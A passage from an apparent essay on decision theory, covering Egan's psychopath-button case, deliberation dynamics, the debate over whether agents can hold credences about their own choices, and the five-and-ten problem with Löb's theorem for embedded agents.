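| Cigarette lesion | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| No lesion | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If she decides on cigars, she concludes that she has the cigar lesion and wishes she had chosen cigarettes, and the reverse happens if she decides on cigarettes. Only refraining is ratifiable, so the rule requires it. But if she starts out giving each lesion a probability of 0.45, either kind of smoking scores about 8.6 under CDT, while refraining scores 0.1. Under EDT, the scores are 9 and 1. By following the rule, she gives up nearly all the value she could expect in order to avoid a regret worth 1 unit.

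### Deliberating until nothing changes

Jeffrey's test applies only to decisions the agent has already made. Brian Skyrms modelled the deliberation that leads up to them. The agent starts with some act credence and works out what each option is worth given its current beliefs. It then becomes somewhat more confident, but not certain, that it will choose the option that looks better. Its new act credence is evidence about the hidden state, so the agent updates its beliefs about that state and evaluates the options again. It repeats these steps until it reaches an equilibrium, where its rules no longer change its credences.

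Suppose Paul starts with an act credence of 0.5, so he gives himself an even chance of being a psychopath, and pressing scores −40. Suppose also that he moves his act credence by half a percentage point for each unit of difference between the options' scores. It drops to 0.3, where pressing scores −22, then to 0.19, where pressing scores about −12, and then to 0.13. The changes keep getting smaller, and his act credence settles at 0.056. If he starts out certain that he won't press, pressing scores 5 and his act credence climbs to the same figure. The same process leaves the man in Damascus 45% confident that he will go to Aleppo.

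In *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory* (2008), Frank Arntzenius builds a theory of rational choice on this model. He starts from the maxim that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. It bothers him that an agent who decides under ordinary CDT will regret either decision before acting on it, though he has no strong intuition that pressing the button is wrong. An agent in equilibrium avoids this regret because it has already taken the evidence from its own leaning into account and finds the options equally good.

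Jim Joyce, a prominent defender of CDT, reaches the same equilibrium by a different argument. As Huttegger describes it, Joyce holds that an agent should make decisions only from a maximally informed state of mind. Paul's inclinations are evidence about whether he is a psychopath, and he can get this evidence just by thinking. If he presses because pressing initially scored 5, he has acted without evidence that was available to him, and the result does not show a flaw in CDT.

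### What Paul does next

Arntzenius calls Paul's final state, in which he has a credence of 0.056 that he will press, a mixed decision. By this he means only that Paul has certain act credences at the end of a rational deliberation, not that he uses a randomising device to decide whether to press. People rarely have such a device, and someone who did would face a different problem with more options. Arntzenius's theory therefore covers how confident Paul should be that he will press, but not whether he should press, which Arntzenius admits is odd.

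On Joyce's view, the acts score the same in equilibrium, so Paul may pick either one, including the button. Brad Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, thinks that CDT needs no additions to handle such cases, and that he, Arntzenius and Joyce largely agree about what to do in practice. Armendt also thinks Paul may rationally stop deliberating before he has full information, and act on the beliefs he has, if deliberation takes too much effort or he runs out of time.

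The verdict that pressing is permissible won't satisfy anyone who thinks it is irrational. If a thousand men like Paul were each alone in his own world with his own button, all in equilibrium and with accurate credences, about 56 would press. Of those, 53 would be psychopaths and would die. The average payoff for the whole group would be −4.7, compared with 0 if they all refrained.

The group contains 100 psychopaths, so if all thousand men had pressed, the average payoff would also have been 0 (900 gains of 10 against 100 losses of 90). In that sense the options tie under CDT. The tie would hold for a man whose reasons for pressing had nothing to do with being a psychopath, but most of the 56 are not like that. Just over half of the psychopaths press, against 0.3% of the others, even though all of them have the same credences and values when they choose. Something else must be making the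 psychopaths more likely to press. If the men picked at random, only one presser in ten would be a psychopath, and the average payoff from pressing would be 0.

Arntzenius uses a case about baseball to argue against EDT, even though EDT followers never press the button and come out ahead. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. Before each game, Mary must choose one of two bets. A bet on the Yankees wins her $1 or loses her $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins her $2 or loses her $1. A perfect predictor tells her in advance whether she will win her bet, but not which team will win. Whichever she hears, EDT recommends the Red Sox, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. If she follows EDT, she therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game. A CDT follower who considers how likely each team is to win ignores the announcement,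 bets on the Yankees and makes an average of 70 cents a game.

Ahmed defends EDT, but he doesn't think the button strengthens the case for it. In *Smokers and psychos*, Ahmed (2010) argues that if CDT is right about Newcomb's problem, it is right about Egan's cases too. Like pressing the button, taking both boxes gives a person bad news. CDT's defenders tell him to disregard it because he can't change what is in the box, and Paul can't change whether he is a psychopath either.

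However, the person who takes both boxes knows throughout that doing so will leave him $1,000 richer than taking one would, whereas Paul, once he has decided to press, expects pressing to leave him worse off than refraining would. Many philosophers would take both boxes and leave the button alone, and they can defend this combination by pointing to that difference. If Ahmed is right, the defense fails and they must give up one of the two choices.

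Part of the reluctance to press may have little to do with whether pressing is evidence of psychopathy. In *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon uses the button to test whether risk aversion could explain some of the intuitions that count against CDT. Pressing risks Paul's life for a modest gain. When he is sure that he will refrain, pressing scores 5, which is 9.5 for the possible gain minus 4.5 for the possible loss. If Paul gave the loss a little more than twice its ordinary weight, he would refrain however likely he thought he was to press, and he would no longer go back and forth. But this explanation depends on the numbers. If his chance of being a psychopath were smaller, even a fairly cautious Paul would again favor pressing whenever he was sure that he would refrain.

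### Can an agent think its way to independence?

Huttegger uses the dynamics of deliberation to revive the tickle defence in Newcomb's problem. Let α be the probability that the million is in the opaque box if the agent takes only that box, and β the probability that it is there if she takes both. Under EDT,

V(one box) = 1,000,000α

V(both boxes) = 1,000,000β + 1,000

so she should take both boxes only if α exceeds β by less than 0.001. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, the gap starts at 0.8.

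If the gap stays at 0.8, deliberation merely makes her more confident that she will take one box. Eells and Jeffrey expected the gap to close, because as she learns what her beliefs and desires are, her choice should provide less and less new evidence. Skyrms modeled this by letting the gap depend on her act credence, so that it shrinks to zero as she becomes certain of either choice, but he found that deliberation could still get stuck.

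Let x be her act credence for taking both boxes, and suppose the gap is 3.2x(1 − x), which is 0.8 when she is completely undecided. One box then looks far better, so x falls. The gap shrinks as x falls, and the options tie when the gap reaches 0.001, at an x of about 0.0003. If x fell any further, both boxes would look better and x would rise again. She therefore stays practically sure of taking one box but, in Skyrms's phrase, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She ends up certain of taking both boxes only if she was more than 99.9% sure of it at the start. CDT forbids taking one box and this agent is almost certain to do it, so the tickle defence has not made the two theories agree.

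Eells replied by giving his agents a growing urgency to act, which makes them avoid indecision. Huttegger objects that a preference about delay is not part of EDT, so Eells had in effect designed a new decision theory. He also doubts that urgency would reliably lead agents to take both boxes.

Skyrms's agent stops deliberating at a point where the options tie, but her choice is still evidence about what is in the box, so she has something left to learn by thinking. Huttegger sees no reason why a rational agent should stop there. In his own repair of the model, α and β move towards each other throughout deliberation, whatever the act credence is, and once they are equal they stay equal. He calls this the independence dynamics, and he keeps Skyrms's rule that confidence shifts towards whichever option looks better.

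The agent may still lean towards taking one box at first. But if, for example, the gap halves with each round of deliberation, it is below 0.001 after ten rounds. Taking both boxes then looks better to her, and she becomes increasingly confident that she will do so. Huttegger shows that this happens from practically any starting point and for a wide class of models. He also shows that the agent's indecision in Skyrms's model was fragile, since the slightest further narrowing of the gap would have shifted her inclinations again.

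What she expects to find in the opaque box depends on extra assumptions. In Huttegger's simplest model, she ends up thinking the million is as likely to be there as not, which he regards as an artefact of requiring α and β to add up to one. In a more general model, he adds a plausible rule under which an agent who is certain of taking both boxes becomes certain that the million isn't there. Under that rule, she starts with a theory that leads her to expect $900,000 and ends up confidently collecting $1,000.

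### How much the model assumes

Huttegger assumes that the agent has access to her own beliefs and desires and can think for as long as it is useful. Lewis wanted a decision theory to serve people with limited self-knowledge too. Huttegger replies that he is comparing EDT and CDT at their best, and that whether a given agent can live up to either theory is a separate question. An agent who follows CDT also needs inputs that are hard to supply, such as probabilities for every relevant causal relationship. Huttegger also cites the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's remark that beliefs about one's own beliefs may be unconscious, so the introspection need not be deliberate.

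Huttegger's result depends mostly on the independence dynamics, which assumes that deliberation keeps moving α and β closer together. Once they are equal, the two theories agree by definition. He shows that an agent who does gain information in this way will not get stuck before α equals β, but he doesn't claim that real deliberation is always that informative. An agent may keep deliberating without learning anything. Or she may believe that the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she could ever find out by reflection, and in that case her choice remains evidence about the box however long she thinks.

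Huttegger sees nothing irrational in such a belief, but he thinks it puts the agent in a peculiar position. For him, an agent acts with integrity if her choice depends only on her credences, her utilities and the decision rule she accepts. An agent whose choice would still be evidence even after the fullest possible reflection must think that something else influences what she does. Huttegger claims to have reconciled EDT and CDT only for agents who act with integrity. For others, the outcome depends on how far the gap closes. In Newcomb's problem, EDT favours taking both boxes if the gap is below 0.001.

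Switching to CDT doesn't remove the hidden influence. A follower of CDT takes both boxes regardless, but if she lacks integrity, she too believes that something besides her reasons helps determine her choice. Huttegger suggests that she may be choosing correctly for the wrong reasons.

Huttegger applies the model only to Newcomb's problem, but Paul's situation has the same structure. If his probabilities of being a psychopath given pressing and given refraining converged as he deliberated, EDT and CDT would agree that he should press if the shared value was below 0.1 and refrain if it was above. Egan's story suggests that they don't converge. If Paul has reflected as far as he can and is still confident that only a psychopath would press, he must suspect that psychopathy could make him press in some way that his beliefs and values don't reveal to him.

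## Betting on one's own decision

Paul's act credence determined how likely he thought he was to be a psychopath, and it shifted as he deliberated. Some philosophers deny that he could have had an act credence. Isaac Levi summed up their view in the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction, and Wolfgang Spohn defended much the same view in the 1970s.

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak version of the thesis from a strong one. Under the weak thesis, an agent choosing between options does not give any of them a probability of 0 or 1. Under the strong thesis, she gives them no probabilities at all. The weak thesis allows Paul's credence of 0.056, but the strong thesis doesn't. Most supporters apply both theses only to the choice the agent is making now, so she may still predict what other people will do or what she will do next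 week.

### What the bet measures

Since Frank Ramsey's work in the 1920s, a standard way to measure a person's credences has been to see which bets she will take. Suppose a bet pays 10 units if it rains. If she is equally willing to buy or sell it for 4 units, her betting rate is 4/10 and her credence in rain is 0.4.

Now suppose that a woman is choosing between A, which is worth 5 to her, and B, which is worth 0. Someone offers her, for 4, a bet that pays 10 if she does B. She has four ways to proceed:

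| | She does A | She does B |
|---|---|---|
| She refuses the bet | 5 | 0 |
| She takes the bet | 1 | 6 |

She does best to take the bet and do B, even if she was almost sure before the offer that she would do A. The bet gave her a reason to do B, so an onlooker can't infer from her taking it that she had thought B at least 40% likely.

Spohn pointed out that only her net gain matters. If the bet costs 2 and pays 5, the rate is still 0.4, but taking it and doing B is now worth 3 to her, so she refuses. If it costs 90 and pays 100, the rate is 0.9, and she accepts because she gains 10. No betting rate fits someone who turns down a bet at 0.4 and takes one on the same event at 0.9. If credences are betting rates, she has no credence in B.

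Levi's argument uses bets on A, the option an agent prefers. Suppose a bet costs P and pays 10 if she does A. If she takes the bet and does A, she gets 15 − P. Without the bet she would get 5, so she loses nothing by taking it as long as P is at most 10. She would therefore pay up to 10, which makes her betting rate 1 for A and 0 for B. Levi also held that an act is no longer an option for an agent who is sure she won't do it. If both claims are right, a rational agent's only options are the ones she ought to choose, and a theory of rational choice can't rule any of them out. Levi preferred to give up act credences rather than accept this.

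Rabinowicz replies that betting on B is not the same as deciding to do B. If the woman takes the bet and then does A out of habit, she ends up with 1. With the numbers above, she should take the bet only if she thinks she is more than 80% likely to follow through. Spohn's argument seems to assume that she is certain she will follow through, because she is certain of her own rationality, but the weak thesis rules out that kind of certainty. Rabinowicz answers Levi with the example of a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle. The motorist may be glad to change lanes and accelerate, but shouldn't agree to accelerate while unsure about changing lanes. Similarly, the woman may be willing to pay 10 for a bet on A and do A, but not to pay 10 for the bet while she has any doubt that she will do A.

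Rabinowicz grants that offering an agent a bet on whether she will do B can change how likely she is to do it, so her response can't reveal what she thought beforehand. She could conceivably forget a bet about next year's action as soon as she has made it, but she has no time to forget one about a choice she is making now. Rabinowicz therefore accepts that a deliberating agent has no betting rates for her options, but he concludes only that credences are not always betting rates. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, also rejects the betting argument. Joyce thinks credences about one's own acts are merely hard to measure, much as a small cup of tea has a temperature before a cold thermometer cools it.

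Rabinowicz describes an arrangement that would not affect the woman's motives. She agrees on a price for a bet that pays 10 if she does B, without having any idea whether she will have to buy the bet or sell it. Suppose her credence in B is 0.3. At a price of 4, buying has an expected value of −1 and selling has one of 1. At a price of 3, both have an expected value of 0. If she judges the arrangement by its worst case, she will accept only a price of 3, which reveals her credence. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely so completely ignorant of which side they will get, and that even the slightest hunch about it would give her a new motive.

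Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answered that he had always meant his argument to be conditional on credences being betting rates. He also thinks Rabinowicz has changed the example. If the woman is choosing both whether to bet and whether to do A, then she can simply choose to bet and do A, and there is no room for doubt about following through. If she does have doubts, A is not under her control. She is then predicting whether she will do A, and her only options are to take the bet or refuse it. Levi accepts that she can have credences about A in that situation.

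He also concedes that a deliberating agent can have act credences without being incoherent, though he calls them a "useless epiphenomenon". If act credences need not be betting rates, then no argument about bets can show that the agent lacks them, and the strong thesis depends on the claim that they would be useless.

### Whether act credences have a use

Spohn argues that there is no point in giving a decision maker probabilities for his own acts, because he chooses the act he likes most, however probable it is. Joyce agrees in part, in that he thinks it is always a fallacy to reason that one should do something because one is likely to do it.

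Rabinowicz thinks uselessness would not be a good enough reason to discard a credence. On Monday the woman may have good evidence that she will order fish on Friday. She still has that evidence on Friday, and merely starting to deliberate does not undermine it. He also thinks the credence could help her, since she needn't spend long considering an unattractive-looking option that she is unlikely to choose.

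Paul's case shows a more important use for act credences. His credence that he will press isn't itself a reason to press, but CDT's score for pressing depends on it. Anyone who accepts CDT therefore has a use for act credences, so Spohn's argument shouldn't persuade them.

Levi and Spohn extend the strong thesis to everything that depends probabilistically on the agent's choice. They have to, because Paul could otherwise work out his act credence from his other beliefs. If Paul gave himself a probability of 0.1 of being a psychopath, his act credence would have to be 0.056. So while he is deciding whether to press the button, he can't have any view about how likely he is to be a psychopath.

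Hájek objects to this spread with a more ordinary example. He is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Under the strong thesis, he can't have a credence that she will worry.

The strong thesis causes more trouble for CDT than for EDT. CDT's formula uses P(s), the unconditional probability of the hidden state, whereas EDT's uses only P(s | a). Levi and Rabinowicz agree that an agent can have such conditional probabilities without having a probability for the act itself. Jeffrey's original version of EDT is still incompatible with the thesis, because it gives every proposition a probability, including the agent's own acts. In the problems where EDT and CDT are supposed to disagree, an agent who obeyed the strong thesis would have no P(s) to put into CDT's formula. Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem, as philosophers usually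 describe it, is not a proper decision problem.

### Asking a guest about his toast

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend a version of the thesis that doesn't depend on bets. They first consider Hájek's objection that an agent's credences would vanish when she began to deliberate and reappear when she finished, without any evidence to justify either change. They reply that real thinkers have such gaps all the time. For example, Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is still thinking it over. It would be misleading to say that she is still 75% confident, but she has no new figure yet.

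That makes the gaps less mysterious, but it doesn't show that deliberation has to produce them. Marple has a gap only because thinking takes time. Liu and Price therefore rely mainly on transparency, as the philosopher Richard Moran describes it. If someone asks a man whether he believes it is raining, he looks out of the window instead of examining his own mind. He answers the question about his belief by answering the question about the weather. Moran thinks the same is true of "What am I going to do now?", which a person normally answers by considering what to do.

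Liu and Price illustrate this with a guest at a bed and breakfast. The owner asks him whether he will have toast, and then whether he expects to order toast today. Ordinarily, he can answer the second question only by making up his mind about the toast, which he already had to do to answer the first. He can come to know what he will order, but he does so by deciding. Liu and Price argue that while he is deciding, he can't treat his order as something to estimate from evidence.

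Hájek finds it odd that onlookers could have credences about a choice when the person making it could not, since that person usually has more evidence. Liu and Price accept that the person choosing has a source of knowledge that nobody else has, but they think that using it prevents that person from using the ordinary source.

But the guest could have a phone app that has tracked his breakfasts and gives toast a probability of 0.9, and he could read it while he makes up his mind. Liu and Price reply that the phone is not part of the agent, because it bears no responsibility for his decision. The guest might also remember that he has had toast nine days out of ten. Liu and Price accept that he can store such a figure, but say that it no longer plays a credence's normal role while he deliberates. Their defence then depends heavily on what counts as a credence.

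In a companion paper, *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) argue that much of the dispute comes from such choices of words. Ramsey defined credences by the gambles a person would accept, which excludes credences about the gamble she is currently considering. Joyce follows the philosopher David Velleman in treating an intention as partly a belief about what one will do, so a half-formed intention is already an act credence. "Deliberation" can likewise mean a whole process with many steps, between which the agent can consider which way she is leaning, or a single step in which she revises her intention. Liu and Price defend the crowding-out thesis only for the single step. They add that Joyce lets a rational agent ignore, while deliberating, her evidence about what she is likely to do, and they regard this view as nearly the same as the crowding-out thesis.

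They are probably right about act credences, but the dispute is only partly about words. Whether Paul is a psychopath is an ordinary question about the world, and everyone in the dispute would count a credence about it as a real credence. Levi must say that Paul can't have one while he decides, but Joyce's version of CDT requires it.

### An agent that includes itself in its model

In *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Irvine, Herrmann (2023) looks for a position between the two camps. He cites Spohn's remark that probably anyone would find it absurd to have probabilities for things under one's own control. He compares this with the end of Hájek's paper, where Hájek says that he will now have a glass of wine and is highly confident, but not certain, that he will choose the red.

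Herrmann wants to describe an agent who sees herself as part of nature, a problem he connects with the AI literature on embedded agency. He requires that everything she reasons about, including herself, appear in her model of the world, and that the model contain only things she thinks might be real. The strong thesis violates the first requirement, completeness, because it leaves her own acts out of the model. Herrmann thinks the main replies from the other camp make a different mistake, which is to give her powers or options that her own theory of the world does not include.

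Herrmann's solution is to treat control as a pattern in the agent's credences. Suppose the woman with the bet thinks there is a 10% chance that someone will offer it to her. She expects to do B if the offer comes and A if it doesn't, so her credence in B is 0.1. If she learns that the offer is coming, her credence in B rises to 1, and if she learns that it isn't, her credence falls to 0. In either case she becomes confident that she will do whatever now looks best. Herrmann calls this desirability tracking, and also describes weaker forms in which the probability of the best option rises but doesn't reach 1. Her credence in rain doesn't behave this way, because learning that rain would be good for her garden gives her no reason to expect it.

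A bet on an agent's own decision disturbs what it was meant to measure, as Rabinowicz and Hájek said, but Herrmann sees this disturbance as an example of the pattern that makes the choice hers. This view also lets him agree partly with both sides. At the end of deliberation, the agent is certain what she will do, as in Levi's argument. Before that, she is uncertain because she hasn't yet taken in everything relevant, and her uncertainty can be an ordinary credence.

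Herrmann admits that this is a weak kind of agency. It preserves deliberation, but not a separate moment of genuine choice. He also leaves open whether desirability tracking is enough for control. It may not be, because if the woman had an assistant who always found out what was best for her and did it, her credences about the assistant's acts would fit the same pattern, even though the acts would not be hers.

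### An agent that does the opposite

A blog post, *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, argues that there is a limit to how accurate a self-prediction can be. In its example, researchers have a machine that predicts people's next actions with 99% accuracy, as long as they don't see its predictions. Bob, a rebel, refuses to do an act if a prediction gives it a probability of at least 0.5, and does it if the probability is lower. If the researchers show Bob the machine's prediction about him, he proves it wrong, whatever probability it gives.

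Bob can also take the machine's place. Let q be his final credence that he will press a button. He presses it if q is below 0.5 and not otherwise. No chance is involved, so a perfectly accurate credence would be 1 if he presses and 0 if he doesn't. But if q is 1 he doesn't press, and if q is 0 he does. The most accurate credence he can have is 0.5. He then doesn't press, so his credence is off by 0.5.

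The post identifies three assumptions that can't all be true: that some process correctly predicts the outcome of every process, that Bob always defies the prediction he receives, and that Bob can use the predictor as part of his decision-making. The argument has the same structure as the proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop.

So no predictor, however well informed, can always be right about agents that see its predictions and act against them. This doesn't support the strong thesis, because Bob has a credence throughout, though a poor one. Other people can still predict him perfectly if they know his rule and his value of q and don't tell him their prediction. The argument doesn't require Bob to have free will either, since an engineer could wire a lamp to light up whenever a predictor's output was "dark".

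The difficulty arises only if he reacts sharply at 0.5. If he instead pressed the button with probability 1 − q, where q is his credence that he will press it, a credence of 0.5 would be exactly right. The difficulty also disappears for agents who are inclined to do what they expect to do. A woman who presses the button when she is confident that she will, and leaves it alone when she is confident that she won't, can predict either act and be right.

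According to the post, Bob may be unable to rebel against himself. If he can't help foreseeing an act once he intends it, he has no chance to defy that prediction. The post also uses Bob to question Joyce's claim about fallacious reasoning. If Bob enjoys doing what nobody expected, including himself, then being likely to press the button seems a good reason for him not to press it.

### The smoker who means to quit

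Suppose a long-time smoker has resolved ten times to go a month without cigarettes and has managed it three times, and today he resolves to do it again. In *Prediction and Decision*, a draft paper for the Aristotelian Society, Hieronymi (2026) would distinguish two questions he can ask. One is whether he will smoke this month, and his record is evidence about that. The other is whether to smoke this month, which he answers by considering his health and finances. Either answer gives him a view of his future, but evidence about what he will do, however strong, is not a decision to do it.

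Elizabeth Anscombe drew a related contrast in 1957, which philosophers now describe as a difference in direction of fit. A belief is supposed to fit the world, whereas an intention is supposed to make the world fit it. If the smoker lights a cigarette on the ninth day, a forecast that he wouldn't smoke was mistaken. But his resolution not to smoke may have been sensible, and the fault lies in what he did.

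Velleman brings the two closer together by treating intentions as beliefs that make themselves true. If a person knows that whichever belief she adopts about her next act will come true, she can adopt either one without going against her evidence. Velleman calls this epistemic freedom. The smoker may well have it about the cigarette in his hand, since becoming sure that he will put it down may be enough to make him do so. But to get through the month he must make the same decision hundreds of times, and his past resolutions have succeeded only three times in ten. Joyce limits this freedom to acts that the agent is deciding on now and thinks depend entirely on her decision. Ramsey thought a person had to dissociate himself from his future self to treat his own future conduct as an open question and ask "Shall I be able to keep it up?"

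The smoker then faces a problem that Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, takes from the philosopher Berislav Marušić. If he believes he will succeed, he is ignoring his evidence, but if he believes he will probably fail, it is hard to see how he can sincerely resolve to succeed. Yet people make such resolutions all the time, and it would be strange if they were all irrational or insincere.

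Vavova borrows Marušić's example of a runner who has kept 30% of her exercise resolutions. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on her running a marathon as on someone whose place depended on a lottery with a 30% chance of success. Vavova thinks the runner should not treat the two cases alike, because she can decide to keep training but can't decide to win a lottery. If she bets against herself while she is deciding, she treats something that is up to her as if it weren't. Vavova still wants her to consider her record when she plans. Similarly, a smoker who knows how often people fail to quit can find support and avoid starting the attempt in a stressful month.

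This is good advice, but the smoker sometimes needs the number. If a surgeon asks how likely he is to have quit by the date of an operation, the honest answer is 30% unless something has changed, and he can give it while fully intending to quit. Hieronymi's view allows for this. She thinks evidence of weakness can support a prediction as well as guide a plan, and she suspects that she disagrees with Marušić on this point.

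Hieronymi goes further and argues that a person can be certain what she will decide and still have to decide it. A woman is considering whether to adopt a child. Her best friend, who knows her well, is sure that she will, and the woman trusts her friend's judgement completely. She still hasn't made up her mind, because she doesn't yet see the reasons the way her friend predicts she will. Hieronymi thinks that the woman can keep the prediction in mind while she decides, and that it will only seem more convincing as she approaches her decision. An opponent would say that she must lose sight of the prediction in order to decide.

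On Hieronymi's account, deciding is pointless when the outcome doesn't depend on the decision. If someone has a genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming fatal, and nothing he does can change that chance, the outcome is uncertain but there is nothing for him to decide. The adoption is certain, but it still depends on the woman's decision. If Hieronymi is right, the weak thesis is false, and so is Levi's claim that an agent no longer has an option once she is sure she won't take it. The woman could refuse to adopt even though she knows that she won't, so a theory of rational choice can still imply that refusing would be a mistake.

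The smoker is in a harder position, because his evidence suggests that he will smoke again while his reasons favor quitting. In such cases, Hieronymi advises changing the evidence if possible. The smoker might throw out his cigarettes and avoid friends who smoke. If that won't work, he can choose a more modest aim, such as smoking less. He should not tell himself that he will be smoking again by Friday anyway and may as well have one now. Hieronymi discusses a similar excuse in Stephen White's example of a man who betrays a friend's secret for his own advantage because he expects to let it slip eventually. She objects that he is acting on the same kind of reasons he would reject as grounds for betraying the secret later.

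She also suggests making a side bet to raise the stakes. If the smoker bets a friend 500 that he will get through the month, he has a new reason to succeed. That is a good reason for him to make the bet, but it also means the bet won't show how likely he was to succeed beforehand.

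## An agent that can read its own source code

The woman who was thinking about adoption trusted her friend's prediction completely but could still consider what refusing would be like. A program that can read its own source code may lose this ability. If it can prove from the code that it will choose one option, supposing that it chooses another contradicts what it has proved. In standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the program can prove any claim about what would happen if it chose the other option.

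### Five dollars or ten

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent and its world as two short programs, A and U, each of which can refer to the source code of both. Slightly condensed, they are:

```
U():
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5, return 5

A():
    for each proof up to some length limit:
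        if it proves "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
        for some x and y in {0, 5, 10} with x > y:
            return 5
    return 10
```

The arrow means "if … then". A looks for a proof that taking the $5 yields more than taking the $10. It takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. U pays out the bill that A chose. If A searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5, although one would expect it to find none and take the $10.

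The problem starts with how standard logic defines "if X, then Y", which is false only when X is true and Y is false. If A takes the $5, the statement "if A takes the $10, it gets $0" is therefore true, and so is "if A takes the $10, it gets a million dollars". A needs to know what it would get by taking the $10, but when it asks the question in this form, every answer is correct once it takes the $5.

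That alone doesn't explain why A takes the $5. If A took the $10, the statement "if A takes the $5, it gets $0" would be true in the same empty way, and nothing would go wrong. The rest of the explanation comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

### Löb's theorem

Suppose A's proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Numbers can encode programs and proofs, so PA can express statements about what a program will output and what PA itself can prove. The notation □P means "PA can prove P". Löb's theorem is that if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

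The statement □P → P means that if PA proves P, then P is true. Löb showed that PA can prove this implication only when it already proves P, although most people would accept the implication for any P, including an unsettled conjecture.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. For any P, logicians can construct a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to □S → P, or "if S is provable, then P". Now suppose that PA proves □P → P. The following argument works inside PA:

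1. Suppose S is provable. Then the equivalent statement □S → P is provable too.
2. If PA can prove a statement, it can also prove that the statement is provable, by checking the proof. So □S is provable.
3. P follows from □S → P and □S, so P is provable.
4. PA proves □P → P, so P is true.

PA has now proved □S → P, which is equivalent to S, so PA has proved S. PA can check that proof, so it also proves □S, and from □S and □S → P it derives P.

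If P is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, then □P → P means that PA never proves 0 = 1, i.e. that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this only if it proves 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. An agent that relies only on proofs in PA therefore can't prove that its own logic is consistent unless that logic is inconsistent.

### The spurious proof

Let P now be the statement "if A takes the $5, it gets $5, and if A takes the $10, it gets $0". With the source code of both programs, PA can prove the following:

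1. Suppose P is provable.
2. Then A's search finds a proof that the $5 yields more than the $10, with x = 5 and y = 0.
3. A therefore returns 5, which means that it takes the $5.
4. U pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
5. A doesn't take the $10, so the second half of P has a false condition, which makes it true as well.
6. So if P is provable, P is true. This is □P → P.
7. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.

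A then finds a proof of P and takes the $5. None of these lines contains a mistake, and PA hasn't proved anything false, so thinking for longer won't help A. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof spurious. A takes the $5 because it has proved that the $10 would be worth nothing to it, and this is true only because A takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly. A takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 by default, so only a spurious proof against the $10 can make itself true. A fairer agent would look for any proofs about what its options yield, starting with the shortest, and take the better option. It would take the $10, because the proofs that each bill pays its face value are very short. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the world becomes harder to predict. If U needed a long, complicated calculation to arrive at the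 same payments, the shortest proof would again be spurious.

People don't seem to have this problem. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may find it hard to imagine taking the $5, and conclude that she would have to be blind to do it. That absurd prediction is harmless because she takes the $10 anyway, but A's is harmful because it is about the better option.

Demski and Garrabrant study this case because it shows that nobody can yet define what an embedded agent should calculate when it considers an action it won't take. They aren't worried that intelligent machines will one day pass up money this way. The answer looks easy to someone outside the problem, who can replace A with a different program and see what U pays. But that treats A as separate from the rest of the world, and A, which is part of the world, can't observe any such separation.

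### Dividing by zero

An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs runs into a similar difficulty. To find out what the $10 bill is worth, it conditions on taking it:

P(gets $10 | takes the $10) = P(gets $10 and takes the $10) / P(takes the $10)

If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, its expected payoff conditional on taking the $10 is 0/0, which is undefined. Bayesian models usually give every logical truth a probability of 1, so an agent in such a model that knows its own code also knows what it will do. Levi would say that taking the $10 is no longer an option for the agent, but this does little to help, because the $10 bill is still on the table.

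Modellers usually assume that no action has zero probability, as in the hidden-state model of the office worker. Everitt and colleagues call such models action-positive, and for agents that act repeatedly they extend the requirement to every history possible in a given hidden state. Their agents follow deterministic policies, so the model gives positive probability to actions that the agent never takes. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch but assume that the model is accurate in the ways that matter to the agent, because they want to study problems of planning rather than poor modelling. That assumption is reasonable for their purposes, but the five-and-ten problem is about where an accurate model would come from.

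Meulemans and colleagues need a similar condition because their agent compares all possible policies, including some with actions that its self-model might rule out. They require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent's mixture of hypotheses must give every possible history a probability above zero. This is easy to arrange by including one hypothesis in which everything in the universe happens at random.

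A small example shows how little this guarantees. Suppose an agent chooses between the two bills every day and has two hypotheses. With probability 0.999999, it lives in a universe where it always takes the $5 and gets $5. With probability 0.000001, it lives in a universe where it chooses at random and then gets $0, $1, $5 or $10, also at random. Every history of these choices and payments now has nonzero probability. But when the agent conditions on taking the $10, it rules out the first universe, and in the second it expects only $4 on average. It therefore takes the $5 every day. It also sees no point in trying the $10 as an experiment, because in the only universe where it does so, its winnings would stay random.

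Meulemans and colleagues prove that an embedded agent's predictions converge to the truth if it gives some probability to the universe it actually lives in, a condition called a grain of truth. The agent with the two bills meets this condition because it gives probability to a universe where it always takes the $5 and gets $5, and that is the universe it lives in. It predicts its days almost perfectly from the start. But the theorem guarantees accuracy only about histories that actually occur, and the agent is wrong about what would happen if it took the other bill, which it never does. Meulemans and colleagues make the same point about dualistic agents. Their plans depend on beliefs about actions they don't take, and those beliefs may be wrong without any observation ever contradicting them.

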